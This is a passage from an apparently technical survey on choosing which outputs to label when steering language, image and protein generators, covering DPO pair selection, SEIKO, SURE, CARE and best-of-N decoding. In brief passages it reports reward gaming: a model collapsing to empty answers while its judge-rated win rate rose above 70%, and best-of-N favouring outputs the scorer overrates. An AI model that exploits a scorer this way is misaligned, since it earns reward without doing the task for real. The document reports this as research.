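The factor P · (1 − P) is about 0.25 for A and B and 0.05 for A and D. The other factor can partly offset this difference, because two outputs of similar quality may also have similar features, in which case comparing them gives little information about the weights.

This calculation assumes that the label's only purpose is to improve the scoring function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring function. Each pair is then also a training example, with one answer to make more likely and another to make less likely. Whether an obvious contrast makes a better example than a close call is an empirical question.

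### Candidates from thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. Each rule selected one pair of answers per prompt, in batches of 64 prompts, and the researchers retrained the ensemble of heads after every batch. In place of annotators, they used a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, to rate answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. They treated the answer with the higher average rating as the preferred one.

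The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each rule's pairs and tested it on four benchmarks, where its mean score before training was 0.506. They also trained a new reward model on each rule's pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the starting score was 0.290.

| Rule | Mean rating of winner | Mean rating of loser | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
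| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For the language model, the rules that seek large gaps easily did best. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as intended, but paired them with other excellent answers and did worse than random choice. These rules are designed to keep regret low by avoiding options much worse than the best one. That makes sense for a website that shows its users the options it is testing, but a paid annotator loses nothing by reading a bad answer. InfoMax's problem was that it favoured small, older models, whose erratic quality made their scores uncertain.

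Further checks reduce the lead over random choice but don't eliminate it. In five repeated runs, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101. More than half of DRTS's advantage in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers. Without it, DRTS gained 0.083 and random choice 0.036. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the active rules' settings on the benchmarks they report, while random choice has no settings to tune.

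The evidence that active selection improves the reward model is weak. In the five repeated runs, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 from the single random run. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more than large gaps when training a reward model, and random selection already provides diversity.

The benefit of active selection also depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated SimPO runs. Random pairs came this close to DRTS only with a large dataset. Still, switching from DPO to SimPO improved results with random pairs more than active selection improved results with DPO, although nearly all of the improvement from switching was on AlpacaEval 2.

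### What one-sixth of the data means

Melikidze and colleagues report that active selection can match or beat the usual methods with one-sixth of the labelled data. This holds for DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed 60,000 random ones, but reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

The label count excludes the millions of comparisons used to train the ensemble's frozen network, a Skywork reward model. The network's features therefore reflected a great deal about preferences before any new labels were collected. In a specialised field with no such model, the early selections would probably be worse.

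Active selection saves labels but not generated answers. It needs all 30 answers to a prompt before it can choose two, while random selection can pick two models first and run only those. For 10,000 prompts, active selection requires 300,000 answers, while labelling 60,000 random pairs requires 120,000.

Another method needs no labels. It pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. These pairs gave the best DPO result in the study, +0.137, but they did worse than randomly chosen pairs under SimPO and far worse for the reward model, at +0.100. Training on pairs from the same two models may teach a reward model to recognise those models' traits rather than quality in general.

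### Candidates from one model

The second line of evidence begins with Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Their rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which are those where the model spreads its probability over many different answers. Among these, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, defined as

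r̂(c, x) = β · log(p_θ(x | c) / p₀(x | c))

Here p_θ is the model in training, p₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant. The implicit reward is high for answers that training has made more likely. A large gap means training has shifted the model strongly toward one of the two answers, and if the annotator prefers the other one, DPO makes a large correction. Muldrew and colleagues reported average improvements of 1 to 6% in win rate (how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers), using models of about a billion parameters.

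*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this rule on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with online DPO, in which the model generates new candidates throughout training and learns from the latest labels. The active and random runs had the same number of labels and training steps. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5.

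Active selection gave no consistent gain over random choice. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were within the noise. With GPT-5 as the judge of general instruction following, the model trained on randomly chosen pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the model trained on actively selected pairs. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice.

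The strongest evidence for active selection came from training Gemma-2B, a fragile model, to be harmless. With random pairs and a reward model called Beaver as the judge, Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The standard deviation over three runs was 15.9, which is consistent with one run collapsing and two staying stable. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The results were similar with a weaker judge, DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues describe one collapse in which Gemma ended up giving empty answers to all 16 sample prompts, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

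However, active selection did not reliably prevent collapses. On general instruction following with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random choice. With a stronger judge, Gemma lost more than 9 points under both methods. Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether active selection prevents collapses or was luckier in some settings.

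### Why the two studies disagree

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | One answer from each of 30 models | Several answers from the model in training |
| Timing | Collect all the pairs, then train | Alternate between labelling and training |
| Basis for selection | Ensemble on an existing reward model | The trained model's own probabilities |
| Prompts | One pair for every prompt | Preference for high-entropy prompts |
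| Main test | Four benchmarks | Win rate against the starting model |

Both active methods look for large gaps in quality, so the disagreement is not simply about whether to compare outputs with large gaps or close calls. A more plausible explanation is that one model's answers to a prompt differ less in quality than those of 30 models, so there are fewer large gaps to find. This is an inference, because neither study varied only the source of the candidates.

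One of Melikidze and colleagues' own experiments supports this. When they restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, its gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. The weak models evidently supplied much of the useful contrast.

The quality of the estimates may matter too. At the start of online DPO, the model being trained is identical to the model it started from, so every implicit reward is zero and the gaps between rewards carry no information. The gaps become meaningful only as training proceeds, and even then they come from the model that needs correcting. The Skywork ensemble could distinguish good answers from bad ones much earlier.

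Oh and colleagues tested only this active rule, so their result does not rule out better ones for online training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an alternative for online RLHF. The method adds an ensemble of small networks to a reward model with about nine billion parameters, and uses the ensemble's uncertainty, rather than the generator's own probabilities, to choose which responses people compare.

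### What the theory guarantees

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner that can choose the prompt as well as the pair. Its algorithm picks the prompt whose best achievable value is most uncertain, then compares the most promising answer with one drawn at random. The paper bounds how far the learner's chosen answer can fall short of the best one, on the worst prompt, after T comparisons. If the scores are linear in d features, the bound shrinks in proportion to d · log T / √T, so halving it takes somewhat more than four times as many comparisons. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, and it doesn't show that random choice would do worse. The paper's version for language models also replaces parts of the algorithm that the proof relies on.

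Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different goal, which is to predict the preferred output correctly in every pair of a fixed pool. The number of labels this takes depends mainly on

ρ* = min over λ of max over v of (vᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ v) / (θ · v)²

Here v is the difference between the features of a pair's two outputs, θ · v is the true gap between their scores, and λ gives the share of labels for each pair. H(λ) is the average information per label, so the numerator measures how uncertain the estimated gap remains. If that uncertainty stays the same, halving a gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

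They also prove a lower limit for any strategy with the same reliability. The main term of their own bound matches this limit up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest true gap. That constant contributes a factor of about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, and about 19 if gaps reach 5. The full bound has other terms, including one for a warm-up phase.

The algorithm with this guarantee is complicated, so Zhao and Jun also propose a simple greedy rule. For each pair, the rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the half-width of the gap's confidence interval, then picks the pair with the largest result to compare next. A pair drops out once its interval no longer includes zero, because the likely winner is then clear.

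They illustrate the saving with d unrelated pairs. All but one have a gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. A rule based only on uncertainty gives every pair roughly as many labels as the hardest one needs, for a total proportional to d/ε². The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments on real preference data, with a linear head on a frozen language model, the greedy rule also led to more accurate preference predictions than random choice and four other methods.

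The greedy rule would select A and B from the four candidates above. Their standard deviations add up to a half-width of 0.5, and subtracting the gap of 0.2 gives a score of 0.3. A and D, DeltaUCB's first choice, have the lowest score of the six pairs, at −2.5. The greedy rule suits tasks in which every pair must be ranked correctly, because it directs labels to the close calls. DeltaUCB is better suited to training a language model, which the DPO results suggest learns more from clear contrasts.

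Zhao and Jun do not show how a better reward model affects the generator trained on it. Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the generator's improvement, which suggests that the effect could be small. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) provides guarantees for the final steered model itself. Its method selects pairs from a fixed pool of answers before any feedback arrives.

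### When to pay for selection

The figures from Melikidze and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when active selection is worthwhile. With all 30 models, using 10,000 actively chosen pairs instead of 60,000 random ones saves 50,000 comparisons but requires generating 180,000 more answers. Active selection therefore saves computing time only if a comparison takes more than 3.6 times as much of it as generating an answer. In their study, rating an answer with the judge took about as much computing time as generating one, so a comparison took about twice as much. Random selection would therefore have used less computing time, leaving aside the extra training time for the larger dataset. Active selection would usually save money when people make the comparisons, because a human comparison usually costs far more than generating four answers, and an expert comparison costs even more.

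Paying is therefore easiest to justify when people provide the labels, the candidates vary widely in quality and the pairs will be used for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB are the rules to try first. It makes sense to include a few weak models among the candidates, and ten models may be enough. On common topics, it is worth trying the free pairing of a large model with a small one before buying labels.

Choosing pairs at random is the better default when all the candidates come from one capable model and another model supplies the labels. It is also hard to beat for training a reward model, except perhaps when only a small head needs training and most of the remaining errors are on pairs of similar quality. In that case, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is a reasonable option. All of these experiments used text, so image generators would need separate tests.

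A team that uses active selection should still label some random pairs and hold them out for testing. The scoring function's measured accuracy will be too high if the test pairs are mostly obvious contrasts and too low if they are mostly close calls.

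## Choosing what to measure when the score is not a preference

A laboratory assay, a simulation or an expert's grade gives one value for one output, so the task is to choose single outputs to measure rather than pairs to compare. Each measurement can cost far more than generating the output did. ProteinGuide chose outputs to measure only once, before any steering. A team that can run several batches can use each batch's results to choose what to measure next. This is a form of black-box optimisation, in which the only way to learn about the true objective is to query it.

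### Which lessons carry over from preferences

Labelling the current generator's own outputs still makes sense. Steering makes unusual outputs common, and a scoring function fitted to the base model's ordinary outputs has to extrapolate to score them. Measuring the steered model's outputs provides labels for the kind of outputs the scorer will be used on.

Alternating between labelling and steering also works here, but each round takes longer. An annotator compares two texts in minutes, while an assay may take weeks and usually handles many samples at once. A few large batches are therefore more practical than hundreds of small ones.

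Uncertainty is easier to estimate with measurements than with preferences. The Bayesian last layer works as before, but uses the features of each measured output instead of the difference between two outputs' features. Measurements also fix the zero of the scale, so free offsets are no longer a problem.

The advice to seek large quality gaps doesn't apply directly, because each measurement scores one output instead of comparing two. A team that wants clear contrasts for DPO can build pairs afterwards without further measurements, since 2,000 measured outputs form 1,999,000 pairs. Measuring some poor outputs still helps, because a scorer trained only on successes can't learn to identify failures.

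Another reason to stay near the base model is to avoid samples that mostly waste a place in the assay, such as proteins that don't fold or molecules that can't exist. In a preference comparison, a nonsensical answer still provides information because an annotator can read it and mark it as the loser.

### SEIKO

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, combined these ideas in a method called SEIKO, on which much of the later work builds. Each round has four steps:

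1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current model, which in the first round is the base model.
2. Measure them and add the results to the data.
3. Refit the scoring function r̂ and an uncertainty estimate ĝ on all the data so far.
4. Fine-tune the diffusion model, without any new measurements, to maximise

E_q[r̂(x) + ĝ(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p) − β · KL(q ‖ q_prev)

Here p is the base model and q_prev is the model from the previous round. The bonus ĝ rewards outputs for which the scorer's predictions are uncertain, so the next batch will contain some of them. One version of SEIKO computes ĝ from the scorer's last layer. Another trains several scorers on random resamples of the data (the bootstrap) and uses their highest prediction as r̂ + ĝ.

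The best q again has an explicit form:

q(x) ∝ exp((r̂(x) + ĝ(x)) / (α + β)) · q_prev(x)^(β/(α+β)) · p(x)^(α/(α+β))

The theory sets β to (i − 1) · α in round i. If we substitute each round's formula into the next, the exponents collapse and leave

qᵢ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(mean of the optimistic scores from rounds 1 to i / α)

This is the tilted distribution with the single score replaced by the average of all the optimistic scores so far. The second KL term therefore preserves the influence of earlier scores, so if the refit in round 4 goes badly wrong, its score makes up only a quarter of the average.

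### Why the queries stay feasible

A protein of 237 amino acids has about 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences, and almost none of them would work. The uncertainty bonus is harmful here because an optimiser that followed r̂ + ĝ alone would move directly towards the sequences least like anything measured, which are mostly nonfunctional.

The KL term to the base model prevents this. Every round's formula includes p(x) as a factor, so any output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, as with any tilt. The base model has learned from real proteins or molecules, so exploration stays among outputs that resemble them.

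The guarantee is strict only where the base probability is exactly zero. A diffusion model that adds Gaussian noise at every step gives every possible image some probability, so the KL term discourages unlikely images but doesn't rule them out. If one output is 1,000 times rarer than another under the base model, it becomes equally common under the tilt once its average optimistic score is higher by α · log 1,000 ≈ 6.9α, which is a small difference when α is small.

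Uehara and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the search loses, assuming that the true value of every feasible output lies within ĝ of r̂. After the KL penalty, the average shortfall of SEIKO's models against any other generator is at most twice the average uncertainty of the SEIKO models' outputs. This is because r̂ + ĝ never understates an output's value, so a model can be overrated only if it produces uncertain outputs, and SEIKO measures those outputs next. For a linear scorer with d features and one measurement per round, the bound shrinks roughly as d/√K after K rounds, much like the earlier bound for comparisons.

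### What SEIKO achieved

The experiments covered three tasks: the fluorescence of a protein, the aesthetic score of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the drug-likeness of small molecules. SEIKO used four rounds in each. The image batches doubled each round, from 1,024 to 8,192, while the protein and molecule batches stayed the same size. Every method had the same number of measurements for a given task.

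| Method | Protein (2,000 measurements) | Images (15,360) | Molecules (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the base model, then fine-tuning | 3.66 | 7.22 | 0.82 |
| One batch, then steering the denoising steps without retraining | 3.62 | 5.78 | 0.73 |
| PPO directly on the measurements | 3.63 | 6.13 | 0.76 |
| Repeated rounds with no bonus and β = 0 | 3.62 | 6.24 | 0.72 |
| SEIKO, last-layer uncertainty | 3.84 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
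| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 7.77 | 0.88 |

SEIKO did best on all three tasks. More surprisingly, repeated rounds without SEIKO's safeguards (fourth row) did worse every time than a single batch from the base model, so alternating between labelling and steering isn't enough by itself. That baseline drops both the bonus and the KL term to the previous model, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

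The SEIKO experiments used trained networks in place of laboratory measurements. In the protein task, this network and the diffusion model were trained on the same fluorescence data. The network returns a number for any amino acid sequence, including ones that would never fold. The experiments therefore test how efficiently SEIKO finds high scores, but provide little evidence about whether its proteins would work.

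A later comparison raises doubts about the KL terms. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept SEIKO's approach to the scorer and the bonus but replaced the algorithm that updates the diffusion model. With the same number of measurements, the new method reached an aesthetic score of 7.87, against 7.80 for the better version of SEIKO, a difference within the variation between runs. The side effects differed far more. On ImageReward, which also reflects how well an image fits its prompt, the new method's images scored about 1.1 and SEIKO's between −1.7 and −1.1. The new method's images were also about twice as diverse by one measure. In these runs, SEIKO raised the aesthetic score but made the images fit their prompts less well, which is the kind of drift its KL terms should have limited.

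The number of rounds matters up to a point. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant of SEIKO with 19,200 measurements split over two, four or eight model updates. Two updates gave a clearly lower aesthetic score, but eight were hardly better than four. It is encouraging for laboratories that a few rounds may be enough, although the result comes from one image task.

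### Grades from one person

An expert's grades are also a measurement, but one person may be willing to give only a few. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes an image generator to one evaluator's wishes, such as a single blue rose in a vase. In each round, the evaluator marks every image as good or bad and picks the best one. *HERO* uses these marks to train a small network that maps images into a space where the good ones are closer to the best image than the bad ones are. An image's score is its similarity to the best image in that space, which turns three coarse grades into a continuous score for reinforcement learning.

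HERO also reuses the random noise that the liked images started from. By default, half of the next batch starts from slight variations of the best image's noise and the other half from variations of the good images' noise. Similar noise tends to produce similar images, so the evaluator spends less time rejecting poor ones.

Hiranaka and colleagues report that about 500 grades are enough for tasks such as counting and personalisation. For correcting distorted bodies, HERO needed a quarter as much feedback as D3PO, an earlier method that takes about 5,000 grades. HERO has no uncertainty bonus and searches close to what the evaluator already likes, which is nearly the opposite of SEIKO's strategy. This suits a narrow request for which the generator sometimes succeeds, but not a search for a protein unlike any found so far. The researchers also note that starting more images from the noise that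 produced the best one can reduce diversity.

### Add uncertainty to measure, subtract it to deliver

SEIKO adds uncertainty to the score because it selects outputs to measure. If the scorer overrates an output, the team wastes one measurement but can use the result to correct the scorer. When the team selects outputs to deliver, it should subtract the uncertainty instead, because those outputs may not be checked again.

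Suppose that a team has two candidate enzymes.

| Candidate | Predicted activity | Uncertainty | Sum, for measuring | Difference, for delivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The team should choose A if it has to deliver one today, but if it can make one measurement first, it should measure B. Suppose the assay returns 2.3 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. B's cautious value is then 2.2, and the team delivers B. If the assay returns 1.2 instead, the team delivers A, as it would have without the measurement. Measuring A would probably not have changed the choice, because even a disappointing 1.8 would leave A well ahead of B's cautious value of 0.9.

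SEIKO addresses only the choice of what to measure, because it trains even its final model on the optimistic score. A team that wants to deliver outputs could add a last round of fine-tuning on the pessimistic score, r̂ − ĝ, or measure its best candidates again. Later experiments with pessimistic selection give some evidence about how much subtracting ĝ helps.

### When the most uncertain item is the wrong one to label

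Sometimes the pool of outputs is fixed and the team can only decide which of them to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies this problem using recordings, without rewards, of movement through mazes and of a simulated running robot. Its method, SURE, requests reward labels for a few recorded steps, fits a scoring function to those labels and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. It then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. SURE seeks uncertain steps when choosing what to label, but subtracts uncertainty from the scores when learning the policy.

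Their analysis bounds the gap between the learned policy and the best one by a sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded data, so labels can't reduce it. The other is proportional to

√E*[u(s)²]

where u(s) is the scorer's uncertainty at step s and E* averages over the steps that the best policy would take. Uncertainty in a dead end of the maze drops out of the average, because the best policy never goes there. A rule that always labels the most uncertain step can spend its whole budget in dead ends.

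Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so SURE estimates how likely each step is to lead toward places that currently look valuable. With w for that estimate, mixed with the frequency of the step in the records as a safeguard, the acquisition rule picks the step with the highest

w · u² / (1 + u²)

A step with u = 0.9 and w = 0.01 scores 0.004, while a step with u = 0.5 and w = 0.3 scores 0.06. SURE therefore selects the second step for labeling, even though it is less uncertain.

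The table gives the percentage of states that each rule had to label to reach 95% of the performance with all labels, averaged over 50 trials.

| Rule | Medium maze | Large maze | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Leads to valuable places only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |

In the mazes, choosing by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues did not test generators, but for a fixed pool of generated molecules, the equivalent of w would be each molecule's weight under the tilted distribution.

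### Labels for checkable answers

In mathematics, once somebody has worked out the correct answer to a problem, a rule-based checker can use that one label to score all of a model's answers to it. The choice is therefore which problems to label. On unlabeled problems, training can use the model's most common answer as a substitute label. This works at first, but training then tends to collapse because the model becomes steadily more confident in its own mistakes.

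In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which problems to label when the budget covers 20% of them. They argue that the choice should depend on how far the correct label would change the training signal. Their training algorithm, GRPO, computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the problem's average score from the answer's score, then dividing by the standard deviation. They define the value of a label as ‖A − Ã‖, the distance between the advantages A under the correct label and Ã under the substitute label.

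Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, giving "12" five times and "15" three times. If the correct answer is 15, the substitute label rewards the wrong answers, so every advantage has the wrong sign and the distance is 2√8 ≈ 5.7. If the correct answer is 12, the distance is zero and the correct label changes nothing. On a harder problem, the model might give eight different answers, all wrong. The entropy is then about three times as high, so a rule that prioritizes uncertain problems would label this one first. But under the correct label all eight answers score zero, which makes their advantages zero too. The distance is √8 ≈ 2.8 because the correct label removes a misleading signal, but it gives the model nothing to learn from.

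The distance is unknown until somebody buys the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers based on features such as answer length and how the answers split. One identifies problems where the most common answer is probably right, and these keep their substitute labels. The other estimates the distance for the remaining problems. The researchers buy labels for those with the largest estimates and drop the rest from training.

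The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only substitutes | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% with the largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
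| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy did worse than random choice on two of the three models. CARE even beat selection by the true distance, which it can only estimate, because models trained under the other rules also learned from substitute labels for the remaining 80% of problems. Many of those labels were wrong, and CARE dropped the doubtful ones. The other rules also did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with real labels, so part of CARE's lead comes from discarding doubtful labels rather than from choosing which problems to label.

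Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for uncertainty in *Learn More with Less*. They trained on 30% of the problems and discarded the rest. When they chose the problems before training, uncertainty was no better than random choice. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% on the MATH benchmark when trained on the problems whose answers it gave the lowest probability, and 70.8% when trained on random ones. When they chose from each batch during training, it scored 72.1% with uncertainty and 68.2% with random choice, compared with 73.2% when trained on all the data. Uncertainty may have helped here and not in the other study because Yi, Hu and colleagues discarded the unselected problems, so no wrong substitute labels could undo the gain.

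The paper's own rule favors problems on which the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong, and it reached 72.9%. Using the rule saves training updates but not labels, because someone must first label every problem to determine which of the model's answers are right.

### When generation is the main cost

When the checker is free and answers are long, generating answers can cost more than labelling them. Most of the rules above don't reduce the cost of generation, because they can only be applied after the model has generated its outputs. Yi and colleagues' rule, for example, requires eight answers to every problem in a batch and then discards 70% of the problems.

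To save compute on generation, a rule must choose prompts before the model answers them, for example by using results from earlier rounds. It can skip prompts whose answers all received the same score, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. But a prompt that was too hard in an earlier round may be useful now, so the rule should retry some of the skipped prompts.

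Zhao and colleagues found another way to make training diffusion models more efficient. Their variant of SEIKO scores each denoising run at four moments, mostly late ones, instead of only at the end. With the same total number of measurements, it matched SEIKO's aesthetic score in about half the training time. Scoring each run 40 times lowered the quality. The method also requires a scorer that accepts unfinished images, so it can't be used when the score comes from a protein assay, which can't measure a half-denoised protein.

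## Steering a language model with a score on finished text

A practitioner can use a score to choose among finished texts, to guide the choice of each token, or to retrain the model. Choosing among finished texts takes the least preparation. Retraining takes the most, but the retrained model generates only one text per query.

### Best-of-N and its soft version

Best-of-N samples N texts from the base model for the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Each query requires N generations and N calls to the scorer, which can run in parallel. The method needs no gradients and no access to the base model's weights, so the scorer can be a rule-based checker and the base model can be a commercial one that returns only text.

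Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. In the introduction's example, outputs A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns C if at least one of the four draws is C, which happens 34% of the time. It returns B 53% of the time and A 13%. The tilted distribution with α = 1 also gives C 34%, but gives B 38% and A 28%. If C's score were 200, the best-of-4 probabilities would stay the same, while the tilted distribution would put nearly all its weight on C.

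Soft best-of-N takes the size of the scores into account. It also draws N texts, but then picks text i at random with probability exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its output distribution q_N approaches the tilted distribution q⋆ as N grows:

KL(q⋆ ‖ q_N) ≤ log(1 + c²/N)

Here c is the standard deviation of exp(r/α) under the base model, divided by its mean. For A, B and C, c² is about 0.78, so the bound is 0.18 nats for N = 4 and 0.05 for N = 16. A smaller α makes c² larger, so the method needs more draws.

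Plain best-of-N is still a strong choice if the goal is to beat the base model in comparisons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it achieves an optimal win rate when the scorer orders most pairs of base outputs correctly and N is well chosen. If N is too large, best-of-N selects for outputs that the scorer overrates. On grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, found that as N grew, the selected answer's score kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

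Best-of-N can't return a text that the base model doesn't produce. If one text in 100 is good, 100 draws include a good one only 63% of the time. Long texts make this worse. Suppose a text consists of ten independent choices, each good half the time, and its score is the number of good ones. The best of four whole texts has 6.6 good choices on average. Drawing each choice four times and keeping the best gives an average of 9.4 for the same amount of generation. Real texts don't split into independent choices, but the example shows why steering before the text is finished can help.

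### Guided decoding needs a value for unfinished text

Guided decoding applies the one-step rule from the introduction to each token, with V as the soft value of the text including that token.

Some early methods, such as ARGS, replaced V with an ordinary reward model's score for the prefix (the unfinished text). *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this has no sound basis. The Bradley-Terry loss on whole texts places no constraint on the scores of prefixes, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still give every prefix a score of zero. Guided decoding would then behave exactly like the base model until the last token.

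Suppose a model can begin its answer with "Sure" or "First", and α = 1. We estimate the soft values by having the base model finish each opening four times and scoring these sampled completions, called rollouts.

| Next token | Base probability | Scores of the rollouts | Average of exp(score) | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| "First" | 0.3 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 6.22 | 0.59 |

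The guided probabilities are proportional to 0.7 · 1.86 and 0.3 · 6.22. If a reward model instead scored the single word "Sure" at 1 and "First" at 0, the probabilities would be 0.86 and 0.14, which would steer the model towards the worse opening.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that ordinary reward models score prefixes poorly. Given only the first half of each answer, seven models identified the better answer 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy on whole answers was 84% to 94%. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found more encouraging evidence that partial scores correlate increasingly well with final scores as a text grows. However, that test covered one reward model and 50 prompts, and a nearly finished text is easy to score. Guided decoding needs good scores early on, when much of the text is still unwritten.

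Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One pulls each token's score toward the final score, and the other pulls it toward the next token's score. The penalties raised accuracy on half-answers to between 58% and 89%, with larger models generally gaining the most, and barely changed accuracy on whole answers. The resulting scores estimate the plain average of the final score, not the soft value, and they average over continuations in the training data, which the base model might not write. A network trained to predict exp(r/α) from the base model's own prefixes would avoid both problems, but this target becomes very noisy when α is small.

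Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on pairs of prefixes, and label a prefix as preferred if the full answer it came from was preferred. Their method outperformed ARGS and performed about as well as fine-tuning, but its token probabilities don't correspond to any single tilted distribution over whole texts.

For a yes-or-no check, such as whether an answer is safe, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value as the probability that the finished text will pass, which an ordinary classifier can learn to predict. Multiplying each token's base probability by this value and renormalising gives exactly the base model's distribution over texts that pass.

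Guided decoding can be slow. Scoring ten candidate tokens at each of 500 positions takes 5,000 calls to the value network, while best-of-16 takes 16 scorer calls. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ARGS took 14 seconds per prompt on average. A value network with one output per vocabulary token needs only one call per position. Rollouts take much more computation. Running four for every candidate would require generating about five million tokens for a 500-token text, so rollouts are practical only at a few positions.

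Guided decoding also needs the next-token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Rejection sampling can apply the same rule without them. It draws a token, accepts it with probability exp((V − B)/α), where B is an upper bound on V, and otherwise tries again. If the bound is loose, most draws are rejected. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network to predict a tighter bound for each unfinished output. Its theory covers autoregressive models, but it tests the method only on diffusion models.

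### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also uses values for unfinished texts, but applies them to a population. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the following procedure for K partial texts:

1. Extend each text by a token, drawn from the base model.
2. Give each text the weight exp((V(s′) − V(s))/α), where s is the text before the new token and s′ the text after it.
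3. Draw K texts from the population, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Promising texts are likely to appear several times and poor ones to disappear.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete, using the actual score instead of V in the last weight.

If four partial texts have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the new population contains on average two copies of the first, one of the second and half a copy of each of the others. Copying reduces variety, so many versions skip step 3 until the weights become very uneven.

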